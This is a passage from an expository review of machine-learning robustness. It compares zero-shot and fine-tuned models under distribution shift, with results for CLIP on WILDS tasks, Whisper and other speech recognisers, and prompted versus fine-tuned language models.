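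2. Keep the features learned from clean data and retrain the head on skewed data. If the fully skewed network does worse than this one, its features have made the shortcut easier to use.

A team with some labelled test data can run a simpler version of the first test. The team fits one new head to the fine-tuned features and another to the original features, using the same examples, and compares the two heads on further test data. If the fine-tuned features do as well as the original ones, they still contain the information and the problem was the old head. If they do worse, fine-tuning has damaged them. The team can then repeat the fine-tuning from a better initial head to see whether the starting head caused the damage, as feature distortion implies.

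Researchers can check for shortcuts differently, by removing the suspected cue (for example, masking the corners of an X-ray) and seeing whether the predictions change.

Tsoy and Konstantinov found that early layers contributed most to encoding shortcuts and later layers most to forgetting useful features. No single block accounted for either effect. The pattern also varied with the dataset and architecture, so a rule about which layers to freeze in one project may not work in another.

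## Camera traps, satellite images and medical scans, where labels win

Zero-shot CLIP did well on sketches and cartoons because its pretraining data contained many of them. Captioned web images probably cover satellite photographs, tissue slides and wildlife camera pictures far less well. Zero-shot CLIP often does badly on these, and fine-tuning the model improves its performance greatly, even when the test data differ from the labelled set.

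### Three tasks from WILDS

*WILDS* groups the data for each of its ten tasks into domains, such as individual cameras or hospitals. The test data come from new domains, or from the same domains in different proportions. Researchers have often tested CLIP on three of the tasks.

In iWildCam, the model identifies the animal in a photograph from a camera trap, a fixed camera triggered by heat or movement. The 182 classes include "empty", which covers about a third of the photographs. The labelled set has 129,809 photographs from 243 cameras, and the shifted test set has 42,791 from 48 other cameras. The new cameras differ in background, angle, lighting and vegetation, which is covariate shift, and in their mix of species, which is label shift. The main score is macro F1, which averages F1 over species so that a rare animal counts as much as a common one. For each species, F1 combines the share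 of the model's identifications of that species that are correct with the share of that species' photographs that it finds.

In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), the model assigns a satellite image to one of 62 types of building or land use. The labelled images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. Both sets cover the same five world regions, but far fewer images come from Africa than from the Americas. The main score is accuracy in the model's worst region. One network trained on the labelled images correctly classified 55.3% of the test images from the Americas, but only 32.8% of those from Africa.

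In Camelyon17, the model classifies small patches of lymph-node slides by whether they contain tumour tissue. The labelled patches come from 30 slides at three Dutch hospitals, and the test patches from ten slides at another hospital, which the organisers chose because its slides looked the most different. Most of the shift comes from differences in how hospitals stain tissue. Half the patches contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

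Networks trained in the ordinary way lost a lot of accuracy on all three tasks. On iWildCam, macro F1 was 47.0 for cameras in the labelled set and 31.0 for new ones. On Camelyon17, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3%, and the lower figure had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across random seeds. On FMoW, worst-region accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% when the training data included images from the test years. Three training methods designed for distribution shift helped little or not at all on these tasks.

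The organisers kept only datasets on which shift caused a large drop, so these drops do not show how often shift causes trouble in practice. They also do not show that zero-shot transfer is better, because a fitted model can lose a third of its score under shift and still score far higher than a model that never used the labels.

### CLIP with and without labels

In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*, Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP ViT-B/32 with a pretrained vision-only network of the same architecture. They trained both on random samples of 3% to 100% of the labelled examples in FMoW and iWildCam. The table gives results for zero-shot CLIP and full fine-tuning. The FMoW figures are accuracy over all regions, not in the worst one.

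| Test data | Zero-shot CLIP | Vision-only, 3% of labels | CLIP, 3% of labels | Vision-only, all labels | CLIP, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, in-distribution (accuracy, %) | 16.3 | 28.0 | 40.4 | 55.0 | 60.9 |
| FMoW, later years (accuracy, %) | 17.8 | 24.3 | 37.9 | 49.2 | 55.6 |
| iWildCam, same cameras (macro F1) | 4.1 | 16.0 | 25.0 | 38.5 | 42.6 |
| iWildCam, new cameras (macro F1) | 6.6 | 9.7 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.4 |

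Zero-shot CLIP did better than random guessing but worse than every fitted model, even those fitted on only 3% of the labels. The break-even size on both tasks is therefore below the smallest sample in the experiment.

Pretraining still helped once labels were available. Fully fine-tuned CLIP beat the fully fine-tuned vision-only network at all eight data sizes, both in-distribution and under shift. On FMoW's later years, it led by 13.6 points with 3% of the labels and by 6.4 points with all of them. Linear probes were less consistent. On the iWildCam cameras in the labelled set, the vision-only probe beat CLIP's with 3% and 10% of the labels.

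With 3% of the FMoW labels, a probe on CLIP's frozen image features scored 30.8% on the later years, 13 points more than zero-shot CLIP, which uses the same features. The features evidently contained information about land use that the text-derived classifier did not use. On DomainNet's paintings and sketches, the probe had scored below zero-shot CLIP, so the labels made the classifier worse there. Changing the features also helped on FMoW, where full fine-tuning with all the labels scored 55.6% on the later years, compared with 40.4% for the probe.

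More labels from the same cameras soon stopped helping much on new cameras. As the share of the iWildCam labelled set used for training grew from 30% to 100%, fine-tuned CLIP's score rose from 35.5 to 42.6 on the same cameras, but only from 24.6 to 25.4 on new ones. We would expect this if most of the remaining error on new cameras were shift error. On FMoW, accuracy kept rising on both test sets. Averaging the weights from the last ten passes through the data raised the final scores under shift to 58.0% on FMoW and 27.8 on iWildCam.

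Two features of the experiment favour the fitted models. First, Vogt-Lowell and colleagues chose learning rates by performance on the shifted data, which a team would not normally have, though this is unlikely to explain a 20-point lead over zero-shot CLIP on FMoW. Second, the small samples were more varied than most small datasets. Three per cent of the iWildCam labelled set is about 3,900 photographs, or 21 per class on average, drawn at random from the whole collection. A team with 3,900 photographs from only five cameras would probably see less improvement from fitting a model when it used that model on a sixth camera.

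### Results from 2025 and 2026

Larger versions of CLIP have the same problem. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports a macro F1 of 9.7 on iWildCam and a worst-region accuracy of 14.5% on FMoW for zero-shot ViT-B/16. The same model scored 50.1% on Camelyon17, no better than guessing. The larger ViT-L/14 scored 64.2%, below the 70.3% of the much smaller network trained from scratch on other hospitals' slides. The ViT-B/16 that Lee and colleagues trained on such slides scored 86.2%.

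The 2025 paper's own method adapts CLIP while keeping its original weights frozen. On iWildCam it beat an earlier method of the same kind by 2.1 points of macro F1 with ViT-L/14 and 5.1 with ViT-B/16. On FMoW it beat that method's worst-region accuracy by 0.3 points with ViT-L/14 and 3.1 with ViT-B/16.

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that few-shot training made CLIP much better at classifying iWildCam photographs, although accuracy there and on FMoW still left considerable room for improvement. On iWildCam, zero-shot methods were better than few-shot ones at flagging images that belonged to none of the known classes. An ecologist who expects unlisted species at a new site might therefore use a few-shot model to name the animals and a zero-shot one to flag photographs for a person to check.

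Fine-tuning on camera-trap labels can also make CLIP less accurate if the new cameras are different enough. *WildIng* (2026) reports results for transfer from Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of photographs from Tanzania, to Terra Incognita, which comes from the American Southwest. CLIP without fine-tuning classified 39.1% and 34.7% of the photographs correctly on Terra Incognita's two test sets. CLIP with an adapter, a small trainable addition to the frozen model, classified 27.5% and 16.2% correctly. Adapters also lowered the accuracy of Long-CLIP, a variant that accepts longer captions, from 42.4% and 37.6% to 30.4% and 18.7%.

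The choice of test cameras probably explains the contrast with iWildCam. iWildCam draws its training and test cameras at random from one international pool, so the two groups resemble each other. Terra Incognita has a different landscape and different animals. In terms of the linear example, the shift error δ² is much larger there, and CLIP's own error b² may be smaller. The fitting method also matters, since the one *WildIng* introduces scored 50.1% and 40.0%.

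### Solar panels in Madagascar

Zero-shot performance can be close to zero when pretraining did not cover the task. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026), in *When Bigger is Worse*, trained detectors to find rooftop solar panels in drone photographs of Madagascar. They used five sizes of YOLO11, a family of object detectors. All five were pretrained on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with boxes drawn around common objects.

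Their main score was mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a detector finds most of the panels with few false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Before fine-tuning, no detector scored above 0.004 at any image resolution. After fine-tuning, the smallest one scored 0.459 at the highest resolution. A tenth of the training data, fewer than 900 images, was enough for 0.421. The training and test images came from different cities, so the labels were useful beyond the cities they came from.

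The score is near zero because the detector can only output COCO's 80 object categories, and none of them is a solar panel. A fairer test of zero-shot transfer would use a detector that accepts a written description of the object, or one pretrained on aerial images. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi state that they wanted to measure what their own starting weights could do, not to test the best available zero-shot detector.

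They also conclude that COCO pretraining gave the detectors nothing useful for this task, but the experiment does not establish that, because all their fine-tuned models started from COCO weights and they trained none from scratch for comparison. Features learned from everyday objects may have helped the detectors learn to recognize panels even though the original output layer had no class for them, just as CLIP's features helped on FMoW despite its poor zero-shot score.

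### Labels from the new site

Data from the new site can remove much of the shift error. The *WILDS* team moved one of the test hospital's ten slides, about 5,000 patches, into the Camelyon17 training data, which had about 300,000 patches from other hospitals. Average accuracy on the remaining nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. All the new patches came from one slide, so they probably served mainly as an example of that hospital's staining.

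A study of knee X-rays used a larger local set. *Cross‐Institutional Five‐Class Kellgren–Lawrence Grading of Knee Osteoarthritis via Multitask Deep Learning* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to grade arthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) on 5,782 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study. The researchers then tested it on 345 X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, which used different equipment. This test is zero-shot transfer in the narrow medical sense.

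Without further training, the network gave the correct grade for 66.1% of the Chinese X-rays. After fine-tuning on 1,606 X-rays from the hospital, with another 344 for validation, it reached 80.0%. The 95% confidence intervals (60.5–69.3% and 70.8–83.1%) are wide but do not overlap.

Nearly all of the improvement was in separating neighbouring grades. The original network already distinguished knees with clear arthritis (grade 2 or above) from the rest, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.981. This means that it would score a randomly chosen knee with clear arthritis higher than one without 98.1% of the time. Fine-tuning raised the area only to 0.984, but it raised F1 for grade 1, where the signs are doubtful even to specialists, from 0.582 to 0.723.

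Several differences between the datasets could explain this pattern. Grade 4 made up 3% of the American images and 17% of the Chinese ones, which is label shift. The two groups of readers may also have used different cutoffs between grades, which would be a change of labelling rule. The Chinese hospital kept only the 2,295 X-rays, out of 3,162, on which two readers independently agreed, so its test set contains fewer ambiguous cases than a clinic would see.

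Alkhatatbeh and colleagues also used the hospital's validation images to reset the thresholds that turn the network's outputs into grades. Resetting the thresholds alone might have produced part of the gain, and would have needed far fewer labels. They did not test smaller labelled sets, so the number of labels fine-tuning needs to match zero-shot transfer on this task is unknown.

### When the labels are biased

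Labels from the right place can still mislead a model if they contain a bias. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) found in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps a fine-tuned model extrapolate to test inputs unlike anything in the labelled set. It did not help when the test inputs looked familiar but the labelled set contained a correlation that no longer held.

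Their theoretical argument uses logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes from a weighted sum of the inputs. If no weights separate the classes perfectly, fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights only in the directions that the labelled inputs span, as it did in linear regression with few examples. For test inputs within that span, the labels alone determine the predictions, so better pretraining makes no difference.

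Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a labelled set with equal numbers of cats and dogs, in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. Suppose an animal's shape, independently of the setting, identifies it correctly 80% of the time. For an outdoor animal shaped like a cat, the shape multiplies the odds of a cat by 4 and the setting divides them by 9. The probability of a cat in the labelled set is then 31%, so the best prediction is "dog". Any model that fits these labels well enough will learn to make that prediction, whatever its starting weights. If the setting carries no information in the test data, the correct probability of a cat is 80%.

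Experiments on altered ImageNet images agreed with the theory. In one, half the labelled images had a colour tint specific to their class, and the other half and all the test images had random tints. Fine-tuned CLIP was hardly more robust than a network trained from scratch with the same in-distribution accuracy. Starting from the zero-shot classifier or using LP-FT did not help. The pretrained models were substantially more robust when the test images were upside down, or when only the test images were tinted.

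In FMoW, a model has to extrapolate to later years, and the labelled set favours some regions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of CLIP and then refitted its last layer with each group of images weighted equally. Pretraining and reweighting each improved effective robustness, and combining them improved it most, since they largely corrected errors on different images. The reweighting step used labelled images from 2013 to 2015, closer in time to the test data, so some of its benefit may have come from newer labels.

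If pretraining can handle extrapolation, a labelled set may not need to be large or varied, only free of bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by having models classify people as blond or not blond in CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Of the women, 24% are blond, but only 2% of the men are, so a model can use gender as a shortcut and fail on blond men. They split the photographs into four groups by gender and hair colour, and measured robustness as accuracy on the group where the model did worst. CLIP fine-tuned on the full dataset was barely more robust than networks trained from scratch.

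They then built a labelled set of only 64 images:

1. Choose 32 photographs, all of women.
2. Use an image-editing model to change the hair in each one from blond to brown or black, or from another colour to blond.
3. Discard any changes the editing model made outside the hair, so that the face, age and clothing stay the same.
4. Train on the originals and the edited copies together.

Every other attribute is now equally common in both classes, so it cannot help predict the label. CLIP fine-tuned on these 64 images was accurate overall and significantly more robust than CLIP fine-tuned on all of CelebA. It also worked on men, although the labelled set contained none. Networks trained from scratch on edited pairs also avoided the bias but needed many more examples to approach the same accuracy. An unedited set with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women worked too, though less well.

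A team with only 64 labelled images might not match this result, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose their training settings by averaging results over 32 small sets drawn from a pool of 16,000 images. They also had to know which correlation to remove, and hair colour is unusually easy to edit without changing anything else. The experiment compares two labelled sets without testing zero-shot CLIP, so it does not show that 64 unbiased labels are better than none.

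A zero-shot model cannot pick up bias from a labelled set it was not trained on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that combining it with a fine-tuned model, as weight averaging does, is most valuable when bias in the labels is the main problem. The zero-shot model may have its own biases from pretraining, which fine-tuning does not always remove. They cite a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which does not. Its predictions were still highly sensitive to tennis balls in the image, while those of a network trained only on CIFAR-10 were not.

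## Speech recognition: Whisper against models trained on LibriSpeech

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares Whisper, a model trained on broad data, with a model trained on LibriSpeech. The two had the same error rate on the LibriSpeech benchmark, but Whisper made less than half as many errors on other recordings. Because the models were matched on LibriSpeech, the gap reflects a difference in robustness rather than general accuracy.

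### The matched comparison

The benchmark, LibriSpeech, contains about 960 hours of people reading audiobooks aloud, with transcripts. Researchers score a speech recogniser by its word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I)/N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words it substitutes, leaves out and wrongly inserts, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Insertions can push the rate above 100%. The character error rate (CER) counts characters in the same way.

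The fitted model was a version of wav2vec 2.0, pretrained on audio without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining) and then fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. It cannot produce text before fine-tuning, so it has no zero-shot version. The broad model was Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts, but not on LibriSpeech's training set. Whisper converts up to 30 seconds of audio into features, then predicts the transcript piece by piece from those features and the text so far.

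| Test set | Kind of speech | wav2vec 2.0, WER (%) | Whisper, WER (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | Audiobooks, clear recordings | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| LibriSpeech test-other | Audiobooks, harder recordings | 6.2 | 5.2 | 16.1 |
| WSJ | Newspaper text read aloud | 7.7 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 10.5 | 4.0 | 61.9 |
| FLEURS | Wikipedia sentences read aloud | 14.6 | 4.4 | 69.9 |
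| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | 17.9 | 7.3 | 59.2 |
| Artie | A subset of Common Voice | 24.5 | 6.2 | 74.7 |
| Switchboard | Telephone calls | 28.3 | 13.8 | 51.2 |
| Common Voice | Volunteers reading sentences | 29.9 | 9.0 | 69.9 |
| CallHome | Telephone calls | 34.8 | 17.6 | 49.4 |
| CORAAL | Interviews in African American Language | 35.6 | 16.2 | 54.5 |
| AMI, headset microphones | Meetings | 37.0 | 16.9 | 54.3 |
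| CHiME-6 | Dinner-party conversation | 65.8 | 25.5 | 61.2 |
| AMI, distant microphone | Meetings | 67.6 | 36.4 | 46.2 |
| Average without test-clean | | 29.3 | 12.8 | 55.2 |

The 55.2% is the mean of 13 reductions, one of which comes from LibriSpeech's own harder test set. Without that set, the mean is 58.5%.

Part of Whisper's lead could come from the scoring. Radford and colleagues standardised spelling, numbers and contractions before counting errors, using rules they had developed while inspecting Whisper's output. Compared with another team's rules, theirs favoured Whisper on WSJ, CallHome and Switchboard. Whisper's mean error reduction on the other nine collections is 61%, so its lead does not depend on those three.

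Radford and colleagues also compared the models with people. LibriSpeech-trained models that matched or beat a human transcriber on clean LibriSpeech recordings made about twice as many errors as the transcriber on other datasets. The best Whisper models roughly matched the transcriber on both. This comparison involved only one person, but a test with professional transcription services gave a similar result. On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings, services using only human transcribers had error rates a fraction of a percentage point below Whisper's. A service that combined people with software had the lowest error rate, 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's.

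### Why the LibriSpeech scores were equal

The LibriSpeech test measures in-distribution accuracy for wav2vec 2.0 and out-of-distribution accuracy for Whisper. Wav2vec 2.0 had been trained on hundreds of hours of the same kind of reading, with transcripts in the same format. Whisper got the same score without that training. Audiobooks contain little background noise, overlapping speech or hesitation, so the score barely depends on how well a model handles them.

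In an experiment with added noise, many models trained on LibriSpeech beat Whisper when the noise was faint. All of them did worse than Whisper when pub noise was less than 10 decibels quieter than the speech.

Equal error rates on the same recordings can also hide differences between models, because WER gives every word equal weight. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as phone numbers and file paths. A later version of Whisper and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had error rates near 10%, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87.3% of the values and Parakeet's 78.8%.

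### Variety, quantity and supervision

Whisper had more varied training data than wav2vec 2.0, about 700 times as much transcribed speech, and no self-supervised stage. Results for other models in Radford and colleagues' paper help separate the effects of these differences. The last column gives each model's average error rate over the 12 test sets that do not come from LibriSpeech.

| Model | Training data | LibriSpeech test-clean (%) | Other 12 sets (%) |
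|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain transformer | Transcribed LibriSpeech | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech audio, then transcribed LibriSpeech | 2.7 | 31.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, "robust" | More and more varied audio, then transcribed LibriSpeech | 2.6 | 25.2 |
| Whisper large-v2 | Transcribed web audio | 2.7 | 13.4 |
| NVIDIA Conformer-CTC | A mixture of transcribed datasets, including LibriSpeech | 2.1 | 12.7 |

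The more important difference between the models is in their transcribed training data. The three that learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech alone have error rates of 25% or more on other datasets, while the two that learned from varied transcribed speech are near 13%. Self-supervised pretraining does not seem to be the weakness, since the LibriSpeech model without it did worst. NVIDIA's mixture probably included training data from some of the test collections, so its average is not a zero-shot result. Whisper did better than NVIDIA's model on CHiME-6, FLEURS and the distant-microphone meetings.

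NVIDIA's result also suggests that a model does not need hundreds of thousands of hours of training audio. Radford and colleagues describe its training mixture as similar to an earlier one, which combined seven datasets and totaled 5,140 hours. Quantity still matters when the transcripts come from the web. When Radford and colleagues retrained a medium-sized Whisper on random subsets of its data, its average error on 12 English datasets was 30.5% with 3,405 hours across all languages, 14.4% with 13,621 hours, and 10.9% with 54,486 hours. The full 681,070 hours lowered it only to 9.9%.

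Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Whisper with open data in *OLMoASR*, so they could change the data while keeping the design fixed. Removing transcripts with repeated lines or mostly capital letters, which are signs of machine-made text, cut a small model's average error from 37.2% to 21.9%, although it discarded 43% of the data. Increasing the filtered data from about 50,000 hours to a million lowered error by only 2.1 points on short recordings.

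Ngo and colleagues also trained the same model on web audio and on a mixture of academic datasets. The web-trained version made fewer errors on CHiME-6 and CORAAL, which they used because neither overlapped with the academic mixture. For the longer runs, they repeated the 113,000 hours of academic audio up to four times but kept adding new web audio, so the two versions had equal amounts of distinct data only in the shortest run.

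Training data may need variety mainly in how it sounds. *Towards Pretraining Robust ASR Foundation Model with Acoustic-Aware Data Augmentation* (2025) found that varied voices and acoustics helped recognisers more than varied wording did, and that artificially altering the sound of a small training set improved accuracy on unfamiliar speech. This resembles the finding that CLIP's effective robustness came from its training images rather than from learning through language.

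None of these comparisons involved fine-tuning Whisper on LibriSpeech. They show that a recogniser trained on one narrow dataset transfers badly, but a fine-tuned Whisper could have kept much of its accuracy on other datasets.

### Fine-tuning on a few hours of speech

In Radford and colleagues' multilingual results, there may be a break-even point in the amount of training data above which fine-tuned models beat zero-shot Whisper. On a set of audiobooks with 10 hours of training data per language, zero-shot Whisper had a WER of 7.3%, against 9.7% for the best fine-tuned model listed. On VoxPopuli, with roughly ten times as much data per language, Whisper had 13.6% and the best fine-tuned model 8.1%. The amount of data is not the only difference, because some of the fine-tuned models had probably also used VoxPopuli audio in pretraining.

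Across languages, Whisper's zero-shot error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in pretraining hours, and this relationship explained 83% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. A language with 1/256 as much data as another would therefore have about four times the error rate, which leaves more room for fine-tuning on a small labelled set to help.

In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), Meta's multilingual model MMS had an error rate of 72.2% after fine-tuning on one hour of Bambara and 19.0% after 20 hours. Across 13 languages, most of the gains came within the first 50 hours, although error rates for Akan and Ewe stayed high. For languages recorded in linguistic fieldwork, *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (2025) found that improvement began to level off after about one hour of training data. With only ten minutes, the character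 error rate for Cicipu stayed near 100%.

Fine-tuning on a few hours of speech can help even when the broad model already covers the language. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes Meta's speech recognition models of the same name, which cover more than 1,600 languages. Versions fine-tuned separately for 11 languages, on 5 to 10 hours of speech each, clearly beat the general versions and often had a character error rate below 5%.

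Children's speech shows similar gains. *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025) reports that fine-tuning lowered WER for native Dutch children from 26.1% to 5.5%. Errors fell by 72% for non-native children, 67% for non-native adults and 65% for elderly native speakers. Each group's training and test recordings came from the same corpus, so these are in-distribution results.

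Larger models have less to gain from fine-tuning. *Adapting Whisper for Lightweight and Efficient Automatic Speech Recognition of Children* (2025) found that fine-tuning cut errors by 55% for the smallest English Whisper model and 36% for one six times its size, but made the large models worse. The paper attributes this to insufficient data. The larger models also started from lower zero-shot error rates.

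*Speech Recognition for Automatically Assessing Afrikaans and isiXhosa Preschool Oral Narratives* (2025) started with only five minutes of transcribed child speech and added adult recordings, adult voices converted to sound like children, and the model's own transcripts of unlabelled child speech. This lowered test WER by 13.8 points for Afrikaans and 21.4 for isiXhosa compared with using the five minutes alone. The isiXhosa WER was still 62.1% on development data, too high for a usable transcript.

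For impaired speech, a small amount of well-matched data can be hard to replace. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) adapted recognisers to Hungarian dysarthric speech, which poor muscle control makes unclear. It used 21 minutes of real recordings and about 10 hours of synthetic speech imitating them. Leaving out the real recordings always made the results worse. On a larger scale, *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) describes an entry to a public challenge that fine-tuned a recogniser several times and averaged the resulting models. The entry's character error rate was 7.8%, against 15.3% for the organisers' baseline.

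Fine-tuning does not always improve Whisper enough to justify the effort. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) covers seven languages, with 10 hours or less of training data for each in its smallest setting. Fine-tuning at first raised Whisper's word error rate (WER) above its zero-shot level of 29.7%. A better-tuned training recipe then produced a small gain that did not meet the study's threshold for significance.

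More hours of training data may not solve the problem either. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), fine-tuning on 785 hours lowered WER only from 28.6% to 25.6%, and expanding the set to 1,367 hours brought no further improvement. The paper points to a mismatch in transcription conventions. Subtitles often reword what people say, so a model trained on them may score worse on a test set that follows different conventions, and adding more subtitles would not remove that error.

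### Results on other speech

Fine-tuning on a different kind of speech can still help if the zero-shot model is poor enough. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that, in every Ghanaian language tested, fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR on Bible recordings improved its transcripts of young people talking about health. The gain was largest for Ewe, where the original model was weakest. In terms of the linear example, the original error b² was larger than the shift error δ² from using Bible readings.

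Fine-tuning a recogniser on a new language can make it much less accurate on one it already handled. *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on Kinyarwanda raised a recogniser's WER on English from 11.1% to 105.5%, whereas with LoRA it was 12.9%. This forgetting may not matter to a team that transcribes only Kinyarwanda, but it would matter where speakers switch between languages.

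Freezing part of the model can mean choosing between accuracy in the new language and accuracy in English. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) adapted a recogniser to Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu. Training only the decoder, which writes the text, gave a character error rate of 34.7% on Lelepa and a word error rate of 18.3% on English. Training only the encoder, which processes the sound, lowered the Lelepa rate to 29.9% but gave 31.3% on English.

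### Broad speech models in late 2026

Newer broad models have overtaken Whisper. In March 2026, the best system on the public leaderboard described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had an average WER of 5.4% on short English recordings, compared with 7.4% for Whisper large-v3. The best model with a self-supervised encoder ranked 53rd. But Whisper is still a common starting point, and several models fine-tuned from it had lower average error than the original.

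24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that in September the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese company StepFun, first on the firm's test, with a WER of 1.7%. StepFun's previous model had a WER of 4.7%. In December, Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* introduced a model for more than 50 languages, and Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* introduced one for 65.

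Scores on public tests can overstate such progress if developers tune their models to those tests. The leaderboard's organisers have added private recordings to make such tuning harder, as Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* explains.

These rankings are weak evidence about the groups for whom fine-tuning helped most, because the English collections that Srivastav and colleagues list are mainly audiobooks, talks, meetings and business calls. In DrivenData's *On Top of Pasketti*, a separate competition on children's speech, a retrained model misidentified 36% of speech sounds from children aged three and four, compared with 66% for a leading open recogniser. For ages 12 and up, the rates were 16% and 42%.

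## Text classification and grading with large language models

Early studies of language models found that prompted models withstood distribution shift better than fine-tuned ones. Many of these studies compared a very large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one, so size alone could explain the result. In studies from 2026, either approach can win. Fine-tuning has helped most when the model was small or the labels reflected rules that the prompt left out. It has hurt a large model whose training labels came from a different kind of grader.

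### Prompting, fine-tuning and model size

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested more than 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets. Zero-shot use and in-context learning were more robust to shift than full fine-tuning. Neither training only a few parameters nor using training methods designed for robustness made models significantly more robust. The benchmark that Yang and colleagues review gave similar results.

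Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues objected in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) that most comparisons of the two methods were unequal. They typically set in-context learning with a model like GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) against fine-tuning of a model like RoBERTa-large (350 million). Larger models tend to generalise better with either method, so a comparison that changes both size and method cannot show which one made the difference.

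Mosbach and colleagues separated the two by testing seven OPT language models, which were trained on the same data and range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Each model received 16 labelled examples, either in its prompt or as fine-tuning data. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get this right by checking whether the sentences share most of their words, but the shifted test set, HANS, contains pairs on which that shortcut fails. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge".

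The table shows fine-tuning's lead over in-context learning on HANS, in percentage points of average accuracy. The examples came from either RTE or MNLI.

| Prompted model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning's lead, RTE examples | Fine-tuning's lead, MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 125 million | −11 | −7 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
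| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

At equal model sizes, fine-tuning and prompting differed by 3 points or less below 6.7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning was well ahead in the middle of the size range and about level with prompting at the top. Comparing only the largest prompted model with the smallest fine-tuned one would have made prompting seem to generalise better.

Fine-tuning's lead in the middle partly reflects how badly prompting worked with these models. With MNLI examples, most prompted models did little better on HANS than always giving the more common answer. Only the largest model did well, and it did so in just four of ten runs. The experiment shows that fine-tuned models can generalise under this kind of shift, but it is weaker evidence that they generalise better than a good prompted model. The prompts also included 16 examples, so the experiment did not test zero-shot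 use.

The form of fine-tuning may also have mattered. Mosbach and colleagues kept each model's pretrained output layer and read the answer from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", instead of adding a new classifier. Similarly, CLIP did better under shift when fine-tuning started from its text-derived classifier than from a blank one. Awadalla and colleagues also found that, in question answering with few examples, models fine-tuned in prompt form were more robust than models fine-tuned to mark where the answer starts and ends in a passage.

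Choosing when to stop training was another source of error. When Mosbach and colleagues chose the stopping point by in-domain accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS, but some smaller models also did well when the choice was based on accuracy on HANS itself. In a test with the 13-billion-parameter model, 50 randomly chosen out-of-domain examples were enough to judge how well a checkpoint generalised.

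### The same labels for a small and a larger model

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared two sizes of Qwen3, a more recent model family from Alibaba. They used both as decision models, which return a probability for each option in a list. They fine-tuned both with LoRA on a mixture of news topics, film-review sentiment, yes-or-no reading questions and science questions.

Five of the nine shifted test sets altered those training tasks, for example by rewording the options or making some news topics much rarer. The other four contained new tasks, such as sorting bank customers' messages among 77 intents. The table gives average accuracy for each group.

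| Test data | 0.6B, zero-shot (%) | 0.6B, fine-tuned (%) | 4B, zero-shot (%) | 4B, fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 73.3 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| Altered training tasks | 72.0 | 80.6 | 90.1 | 89.5 |
| New tasks | 39.4 | 43.9 | 68.4 | 68.3 |
| All nine shifted sets | 57.5 | 64.2 | 80.4 | 80.1 |

Fine-tuning helped the 0.6B model, especially on altered versions of tasks it had trained on, and made almost no difference to the 4B model. The 4B model hardly improved in-distribution either, so these labels probably contained little that it had not already learned. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the 4B model was trained on 250 examples per task and the 0.6B model on 500.

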